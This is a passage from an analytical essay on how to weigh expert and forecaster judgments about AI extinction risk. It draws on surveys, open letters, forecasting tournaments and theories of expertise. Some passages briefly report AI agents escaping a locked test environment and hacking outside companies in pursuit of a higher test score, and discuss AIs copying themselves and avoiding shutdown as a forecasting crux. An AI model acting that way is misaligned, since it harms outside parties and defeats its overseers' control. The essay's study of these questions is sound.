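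Grace doubts that her respondents meant a tiny chance when they wrote 5 per cent. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* she points out that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1, and that many people entered much higher numbers. Everyone also answered a separate question about the long-run effects of AI that outdoes people at every task, and the median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, was again 5 per cent. So most of the researchers who answered seem unwilling to rule out a catastrophe. This counts against the belief, which Brooks encouraged, that only people outside AI worry about it.

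It is much less clear that the researchers agreed with the people warning about AI risk. When asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55 per cent of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A researcher can hold both opinions, for instance by thinking that the public worries about the wrong things.

These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, when Grace said they would come "soon". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. A newer project, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), requires more thought from its experts, who spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explain their answers in writing.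 But its first three rounds concentrated on AI progress, scientific discovery and adoption, so they do not replace the extinction figures.

### The people who did not answer

About 15 per cent of the researchers Grace emailed responded. If all the others would have put the risk below 10 per cent, the share putting it at 10 per cent or more would fall from the 47 per cent in the table to about 7 per cent of everyone she emailed. Nobody thinks the bias was that extreme, but the response rate does not rule it out. When Grace (2024) posted *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the results, a reader called lilly objected that unconcerned researchers may not have opened the survey.

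Grace's reply is fairly strong. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. Only about 10 per cent said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had given the subject little or no thought, the median estimate of the risk was also 5 per cent, so a high turnout of worried enthusiasts cannot explain that figure.

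However, this defence makes the answers less useful as evidence about AI. The survey looks representative because it includes respondents who had barely considered the question. Their knowledge of machine learning may have informed their guesses, but they had not weighed the arguments about catastrophe. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9 per cent. Grace and colleagues admit they can't tell whether thinking about it had raised these respondents' estimates or worried people had thought about it more.

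Senior researchers were also less likely to take part. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 per cent as likely to participate as the average person contacted. This probably had little effect on the results, because Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that seniority made little difference to how people rated the chance of an extremely bad outcome.

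An older survey shows how selection can affect results when organisers are less careful. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 how likely human-level AI was to end in an existential catastrophe. Two groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. Their response rates were 49 and 65 per cent, and their average answers were 18 and 24 per cent. The other two groups were a Greek association of AI researchers and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Their response rates were only 10 and 29 per cent, and their average answers were 6 and 8 per cent.

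The published average across all respondents was 18 per cent. If each group is weighted by how many people Müller and Bostrom invited, rather than how many replied, the average falls to about 12 per cent. The conference-goers may have been right, but a headline that "experts" put the risk at 18 per cent would mostly have reflected the opinion of people who had already come to hear about the subject.

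Self-selected audiences can differ even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event at Harvard almost the same question as the first one in Grace's table. Their average answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among Grace's researchers. AI had advanced in the meantime and the wording differed slightly, but self-selection probably explains much of the gap.

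### Do unconcerned experts know the arguments?

A researcher may call the risk small after studying the arguments and finding them weak, or without ever having met them. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* tries to distinguish the two. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the study. The survey drew 111 responses. About 66 per cent of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent worked on AI safety. (These percentages fit 86 answers better than 111, so there were probably only about eight safety researchers.)

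Field asked respondents how well they knew four AI safety terms. One was scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Another was coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. The middle column gives the remainder after subtracting the two published figures.

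| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

The study's abstract mistakenly says that only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. That figure covers only those who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16 per cent knew a little about it, so at least 37 per cent had heard of it, as had some of the 63 per cent in the first column. Even so, a striking number of AI experts knew little or nothing about an idea that is central to the case for worrying.

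The link between unfamiliarity and low concern appeared in several answers. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, a weak relationship that accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

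The safety researchers may explain most of the link. They disagreed more strongly than everyone else, by about 1.5 standard deviations, that people overstate the risks. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, which seems likely for people who work on the subject, eight such people among 86 would produce a correlation of about −0.19 by themselves, even if familiarity made no difference among the other 78. Repeating the analysis without them would show how much of the link remains.

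Field leans towards the explanation that people are unconcerned because they are unfamiliar with the arguments, and the study included a small test of it. Respondents read a randomly assigned passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. If the explanation were right, the warnings should have made respondents more worried. Opinions moved slightly in that direction, but not enough to distinguish from chance. The test was too weak to settle much, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, and people learn little from a few minutes with an excerpt.

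The causation could also run the other way, if people who find the danger implausible don't bother to read about it. That would be sensible, as nobody studies every alarming idea they think is wrong. But their low concern would then have come before they knew the arguments, so their opinion should count for less than that of a critic who has read them and can answer them.

A third possibility is that the vocabulary belongs to one school of thought. Yudkowsky came up with coherent extrapolated volition, and people mostly meet the term by reading him or his circle. Similarly, people who can define succussion, the vigorous shaking of homeopathic remedies, probably think better of homeopathy than the average chemist does, but that doesn't show that chemists are missing something. Field's own results support this reading. About half the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop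 drives towards self-preservation and control, although 63 per cent barely knew the term for the reasoning behind that prediction. So at least 14 per cent accepted the conclusion while barely knowing the term.

The same applies to the survey's machine-learning terms. Some 41 per cent of these experts had at most heard of Markov random fields, but that does not mean they were ignorant of machine learning. The safety researchers, who knew the most about the arguments for danger, knew somewhat less than the others about machine learning, particularly its harder topics. This is the opposite of the weakness Field emphasises, but the sample included only eight safety researchers, so the finding is tentative.

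Each of the three explanations is probably true of some people. The results come from a vocabulary test, which cannot show whether critics of AI risk would change their minds if they did the reading. It would be more useful to ask respondents for the best argument that AI is dangerous and the best reply to it, and to have people on both sides grade the answers.

Field found apparent consensus on one point, with about 77 per cent of respondents agreeing that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. People can agree that a danger deserves attention without agreeing about its size, and campaigners who write open letters rely on this.

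### Three letters and their signers

Since 2023 three short statements about advanced AI have attracted particular attention.

| Date | What the letter supports | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Heads of leading AI companies, and hundreds of AI scientists and other experts |
| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 50,000 people, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures |
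| July 2026 | US government help in building the means to slow automated AI development if that becomes necessary | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies |

TIME reported that the signers of the 2023 statement included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton also signed. Many of the signers knew the technology deeply. Their signatures show that they took the risk of extinction seriously, but are little evidence of how likely they thought it was, because a person could sincerely sign whether they put the chance at 1 per cent or 90.

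The signers of the 2025 statement were a much wider group. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* calls it the broadest ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. A bishop or politician who signs is exercising a citizen's right to say what society should permit, but the signature is not evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. The statement leaves that question to experts by asking for a ban that would last until there is a "broad scientific consensus", which most of the signers could not supply themselves.

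The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" came from people much closer to the technology. On the first day it had 1,134 signers, all from companies building the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A day later, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the list had passed 1,200 and included senior executives.

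Some of the signers were not researchers. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list, shows the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI near the top, and a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer further down. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, so about three-quarters came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signers also disagreed with each other. Seventy of them left comments. Danny Sawyer of Google expected any attempt to control the pace to be extremely difficult, and thought a careless one could do more harm than good. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe progress was dangerously fast yet. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. They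 could all sign because the letter asks only for the ability to slow down and does not call for a pause.

### When ten signatures are one opinion

Goldman's warning about experts who defer to one another also applies to signatures on open letters. A guru's followers would agree with him just as readily if he were wrong, so their agreement cannot show that he is right.

The likelihood ratio of a signature measures how strongly it counts as evidence that the danger is serious. It is the probability that the person would sign if the danger were serious, divided by the probability that they would sign if it were not. A reader multiplies their earlier odds that the danger is serious by this ratio to get their new odds. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

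A reader who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a serious danger exists has odds of 1 to 9. Ten researchers then sign a letter warning of it, and the list of names doesn't show whether they judged independently. If they did, and each was twice as likely to sign if the danger is real, the reader multiplies the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The odds become 1,024 to 9, a probability of about 99 per cent. If the first signer judged independently and the other nine copied, only the first signature counts, and the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent.

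Real people are rarely pure copiers. A researcher may sign because a respected colleague did, but would have refused if the text had seemed foolish. Suppose that each of the nine later signers would follow the first 96 per cent of the time if the danger were serious, and 80 per cent of the time if it were not. Each later signature then has a ratio of 0.96 ÷ 0.80, or 1.2. That small amount of independent judgment makes a big difference:

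| Ratio for each of the nine later signatures | Reader's final probability |
|---|---|
| 1 (pure copying) | 18% |
| 1.1 | 34% |
| 1.2 | 53% |
| 1.5 | 90% |
| 2 (full independence) | 99% |

A letter can be informative even if its signers know and influence each other. Even a signer who only copies someone else's view can give outsiders evidence about that person's judgment. For example, if a good engineer who has worked with Amodei for years always follows his judgment on safety, that is a reason to think better of it.

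But the same arithmetic should make anyone suspicious of long lists. If each of the 1,134 first-day signatures had a likelihood ratio of only 1.01, together they would multiply the odds by nearly 80,000 and make our reader almost certain, which no petition should do. The signers have read much the same things and work in much the same places, so the thousandth signature must add practically nothing once a reader has seen the first 999, and a new reason for worrying would be stronger evidence than another thousand names.

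The people who did not sign matter too. Suppose that 100 researchers consider a letter, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of signing if the danger is serious and a 5 per cent chance if it is not. A signature has a ratio of 2, as before, but a refusal has a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, which slightly favours the view that the danger is not serious. If ten sign and ninety refuse, all independently, our reader should put the chance that the danger is serious at about 47 per cent, rather than the 99 per cent implied by the signatures alone. But organisers publish only the names of those who signed, so an outsider cannot know how many of the others never saw the letter, or agreed with it but disliked petitions.

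Survey answers are more independent than signatures on an open letter. Grace's respondents answered through private links, without seeing a list of famous names, and those who thought the risk was zero could say so. Their answers still weren't fully independent, because people who go to the same conferences pick up the same opinions.

### How to tell whether people judged for themselves

The timing of an open letter can reveal a shared cause behind its signers' agreement. On 21 July 2026, a week before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident shook even Altman. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited it as a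 clear warning sign in his comment on the letter.

People who respond to the same event are not copying each other, but a reader who is already more worried because of the escape should not count it again for every signer who cites it. The signers add only their interpretation of it, which may be valuable if they know how such systems work.

Comments about a signer's own work are more informative. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models were doing more of his team's work every month and had significantly sped it up. Dawn Song of Meta cited evaluations in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. These are separate observations, and an outsider could ask for the data behind both. But only 70 of the 1,134 signers left a comment, so the list doesn't show why the other 94 per cent or so signed.

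Some people may sign open letters more to send a message to colleagues than to report what they know about the danger. That is a good reason to sign. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at the various companies, in China as well as the United States, see that the others also want to slow down.

Signing the letter took less courage than it might seem, at least at the two companies that supplied most of the names. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement of support in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Employees who agreed with their bosses may have been sincere, but they had reason to sign whatever they believed. The 267 people who signed anonymously could not have done it to impress a manager, but outsiders can't check what they know.

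Disagreement on other questions is a better sign of independence. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI risk. If people who disagree about nearly everything else agree on one claim, they have probably not just adopted their group's view. The signers disagreed about whether a slowdown would work, which makes their agreement on the need for an option more credible but also shows how modest that agreement was.

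The organisers of the next open letter could learn much more with little extra work. Before showing anyone the list of names, they could ask each person for a probability of catastrophe, the main reason for it, and who or what first persuaded them. They could also count the people who read the letter and declined to sign. If most signers named the same essay or colleague, readers could treat their agreement as closer to one opinion than to many independent ones.

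## A forecasting tournament between specialists and generalists

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It asked 169 participants to estimate privately how likely various global disasters were and to write down their reasons, before letting them see what anyone else had said. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risks with the institute, gives the split as 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts.

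The superforecasters were generalists who had proved unusually accurate on questions such as foreign elections and the price of gold, but mostly over two years or less. The domain experts, or specialists, knew about AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general, but had not had to show that they could forecast.

### Who took part, and what they were paid for

The institute advertised for specialists and wrote to university departments, research laboratories, think tanks and organisations that work on existential risk. About 500 people applied, and analysts chose among them based on their publications and work history. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, calls the resulting group a convenience sample in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

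About 42 per cent of the specialists and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had been to a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement takes existential risk unusually seriously. The 14 specialists in biological risk included eight graduate students and one professor. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, saw only part of the tournament but noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his impression that he knew as much about AI risk as any specialist he dealt with.

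So these specialists were hardly the leaders of their fields, and many had probably begun to worry before they applied. Selection may also have skewed the tournament in other directions. Karger suspects that some of the most alarmed specialists were too busy to join, and three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong.

The tournament had four stages:

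1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed theirs in teams with other superforecasters, and specialists with other specialists.
3. The institute merged the teams, so that each contained both kinds of people.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own.

The participants wrote more than five million words of explanation. Teammates voted on whose comments were most useful, and the winners got cash.

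Paying for accuracy was easy enough for questions with answers by 2024 or 2030. The institute set money aside and promised to divide it by a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to do best by stating what they really believe. One such rule is the Brier score, where lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Her report doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest when she reports what she believes.

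No one can be paid for correctly forecasting extinction in 2100. For such questions, the institute also asked participants to predict what superforecasters and specialists would say, and paid those who came close. It had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public with short-run questions. People paid to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for being right, and better than people paid nothing. This supports using the method where superforecasters are known to be accurate, but on extinction the method mainly rewards knowing what superforecasters think. The institute therefore based its main results on participants' unpaid answers about their own beliefs.

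### Catastrophe and extinction by 2100

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table gives each group's median forecast. The overall figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and most of the others come from Karger's interview and Williams.

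| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction caused by disease, natural or engineered | 1.01% | 0.012% |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | almost the same |

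For AI, nuclear war and disease, "specialists" means the people who study that particular subject. Only seven disease specialists answered the final survey about disease, so the 1.01 per cent figure mainly reflects the opinions of a few people.

The last row shows that specialists and superforecasters agreed about the danger from asteroids, which people can estimate from how often large ones have hit the Earth. They disagreed about dangers with no such record. Specialists were therefore not more pessimistic about every danger, although people who worried about AI also tended to worry about nuclear weapons and disease. Karger thinks this tendency may reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is. It could also reflect a real connection between the dangers, since someone who expects AI to make bioweapons easier to build should worry more about both.

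Forecasts of extinction may also depend on how people use very small numbers. In the tournament's companion survey, members of the public first gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for extinction. After seeing the odds of events such as death by lightning, the same people gave a median of 1 in 15 million, a nearly millionfold drop. When the institute ran a follow-up without the rarest examples, several respondents picked the lowest number left on the list. They seem to have been using whatever numbers were available to mean "very unlikely". By September 2024 the institute had not tried this on specialists or superforecasters. Both groups are more used to probabilities, but it would be surprising if the effect vanished entirely.

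### Four months of argument

The specialists' median forecast for extinction caused by AI fell from 6 per cent to 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 per cent to 0.38 per cent. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, and the ratio between the medians fell from 12 to about 8. This modest movement is hard to interpret because 51 per cent of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Karger doubts that those who left would have changed their minds much.

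Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some conversations were excellent and others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one exchange, a specialist said his forecast rested on a book by Toby Ord, a philosopher who puts the risk of existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. The superforecaster was partly right, because a specialist who adopts Ord's number adds no evidence for it. But Ord had spent years on the question, so his opinion was surely worth something, and neither person could work out how much.

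McCluskey found that many superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as another round of hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He had one success, with someone who could not see how an AI could understand causes, when he pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect. The two had dozens of questions to discuss and never got to whatever else they disagreed about.

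Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation for the participants' failure to persuade each other. Participants may have been looking for evidence that they had been right all along, rather than weighing it as ideal reasoners would, and they may have done so more freely about dates too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, and they overestimated how worried everybody else was.

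The overestimate suggests that they had been talking mostly to each other, but the other pattern is weaker evidence of bias. Someone who honestly expects AI to improve exponentially will make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100, because the start of an exponential curve looks nearly flat.

### Eight more weeks with 22 people

Critics of the tournament could say that its participants had divided their attention among too many questions. So in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute reports that it recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists recommended the concerned group. The median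 sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and learned to summarise each other's arguments well.

The sceptics raised their estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned participants lowered theirs from 25 to 20 per cent. The definition of existential catastrophe included a permanent collapse of civilisation. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to the danger after the release of GPT-4, which had little to do with the sceptics.

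Yet they agreed about a good deal:

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outdoes people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| A very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |

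The sceptics expected powerful AI this century and mostly thought it could well cause a disaster eventually, but they expected people to stay in charge for four centuries longer than the concerned group did. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a cleverer species, arrived. They also disagreed about how far to trust arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. Technical knowledge would not settle either disagreement.

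The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the two groups by only about 1.2 points. The sceptics gave such a finding roughly a 1 per cent chance. It would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to about 1 per cent, which is still far below the other group's estimate.

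### Scoring the first 38 questions

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Karger had guessed the year before that the results would be muddled, with specialists perhaps ahead on AI, and he was right. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain.

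Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend.

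The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions are a poor test of who can foresee a break in a trend, and people who fear extinction from AI are predicting a very large one.

Most of the breaks that occurred were in AI. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent.

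The event happened, so the superforecasters' Brier score on the question is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the specialists' is (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84. The worst possible score is 1, and a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. By this measure both groups did terribly, and the specialists were only slightly better. The likelihood ratio shows a larger difference. The specialists had thought the result 8.6 ÷ 2.3, or about 3.7, times as probable as the superforecasters had, so the result multiplies the odds that the specialists' picture of AI was nearer the truth by about 3.7.

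The specialists also made better forecasts of how language models would score on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), knowledge of many academic subjects (MMLU) and understanding of long texts (QuALITY).

| What AI achieved | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
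| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The four results, like Kokotajlo's predictions, are not independent of one another, so multiplying their ratios together, which gives about 65, overstates the evidence in favor of the specialists. A fair figure is probably nearer 3 or 4.

The specialists did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024; superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year; superforecasters had expected 320,000 and specialists 600,000. In each case the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which helped their accuracy when progress was fast and hurt it when progress was slow. This may be why neither group was more accurate overall.

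The institute then checked whether forecasters' short-run accuracy was related to their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence a novice could have about an expert, but here a novice can't use it to choose between 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. There were only 38 questions, many of them easy, so a weak connection could have gone unnoticed.

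### A panel that keeps answering

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed the same people every month since June 2025. It started with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. They have stronger credentials than the specialists in the 2022 tournament. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry experts work at five leading AI companies. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part.

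Experts disagreed widely, but their predictions differed little by profession. Economists did not stand out as sceptics, nor company employees as enthusiasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared every pair of professions on each relevant question and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 cases, not many more than chance would produce.

In 2025 the panel forecast whether AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famously hard problems in mathematics, by 2040. The median expert gave this a 60 per cent chance. A quarter of the experts said 81 per cent or more, and a quarter said 30 per cent or less. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the problems.

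The median answer of 60 per cent did well as a forecast for 2040, with a Brier score of (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. But it implied only about an 8 per cent chance by November 2026, if the probability is spread at a steady rate over the roughly 15 years to the end of 2040. People who expected AI to keep improving would have put the chance by that date even lower. A forecast of 8 per cent would have scored about 0.85, nearly the same as the specialists' score on the Olympiad.

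In April and May 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger effect than they had nine months earlier. Panel members rate AI's likely effect by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed.

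The superforecasters had moved further, and on some questions they now expected faster progress than the experts. They thought AI would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Even these forecasts may be too slow. Both groups predicted that the longest task AI could do at that success rate would reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had already reached three hours and six minutes.

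For one question, which caused a dispute, the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI up to the end of 2030 and predicted what share of its members would then choose each as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 per cent, which the institute reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress.

Critics correctly pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one expert is 99 per cent sure that 30 per cent of the panel will choose "slow", and another is only 51 per cent sure of it. Both will answer 30, though they differ greatly in confidence. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote may think her almost certain to be elected. The blogger titotal, who had also criticised the model behind *AI 2027* in detail, helped persuade the institute to correct its report.

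They also complained that even the "slow" description was ambitious, since it had AI doing about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots making coffee. The institute answered that people who expected less could still choose it as the nearest match, and that some respondents thought it had already come true. METR's result in May makes the programming part look less ambitious than it did, but not the part about robots. Even well-chosen experts can only give answers as informative as the question they are asked, which readers of a headline figure seldom see.

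### Can anyone be an expert on extinction?

In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, wrote a paper together on when to trust it. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein admired the snap decisions of firefighters and nurses. They agreed that trustworthy intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the cues available to the expert predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn what the cues mean. A nurse in a neonatal ward meets both conditions, and some nurses can tell that a premature baby has an infection before the blood test shows it. People who pick individual shares or make long-range political forecasts do not meet both conditions, and their confidence doesn't indicate that they are accurate.

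The superforecasters come close to meeting these conditions on questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody meets them on extinction. Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody has learned which cues precede it, and nobody will get feedback on a forecast for 2100 in time to improve. A specialist's feeling that 3 per cent is about right therefore deserves no special trust, and neither does a superforecaster's feeling that it is far too high.

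But Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and people can also calculate. An astronomer who has never seen an asteroid wipe out a species can still use craters and orbits to estimate how often one will. That is presumably why the two groups agreed about asteroids. No one has comparable evidence for AI. People can examine each step of the arguments, but the probability they give it is still mostly a judgment.

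If nobody can show expertise directly, asking the experts who is good can mislead an outsider. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), describes this problem in subjects called cognitive islands, where it takes an expert to recognise an expert. These subjects have no test of skill that an outsider can apply, and no link to another subject that has one. Medicine isn't an island, because patients can see whether they get better. Nguyen thinks moral and artistic judgment may be islands.

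Nguyen warns of a trap for outsiders on an island, though he doesn't conclude that they are helpless. Somebody with slightly bad judgment chooses a slightly bad adviser, learns the adviser's standards, and uses them to choose the next adviser, who is worse, though each step feels like progress. This could happen to a newcomer to AI risk who learns from worried people to admire long chains of argument, or from sceptics to dismiss them. The adversarial collaboration found a hint of this, since one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is mostly because people expect peers they respect to change their minds only for good reasons, which is sensible if they chose those peers well.

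The best reply is that extinction is linked to questions whose answers can be checked. Before AI could cause extinction, engineers would have to build far more capable systems, some of those systems would have to acquire dangerous goals, and people would have to fail to stop them. Outsiders can check forecasts about capabilities within a few years. They can also check some forecasts about goals by testing the systems, and some about governments by watching what they do. On Nguyen's definition, links like these keep the subject from being a complete island. Kokotajlo's 2021 story passed a test of this kind, and the specialists' forecasts about AI did too, though less impressively.

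The test is only partial. A reader who starts out equally inclined to believe the specialists' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent would put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1.7 per cent. If the four AI results favour the specialists by 3 to 1, that estimate rises to about 2.3 per cent. Even that rise assumes that people who are right about test scores are also right about extinction, and the accuracy study found no sign of such a connection.

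When the institute asked the superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, their median forecast for extinction rose only from 0.38 to 1 per cent. They could therefore admit that they had been wrong about the pace of AI and still disagree with the specialists about its consequences. Testing that disagreement would require more questions about the goals and control of AI, such as the one about METR, and fewer about exam results.

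Many more of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and specialists at 9 per cent, so the specialists would again score better if he has, but the two groups would score about the same if he hasn't.

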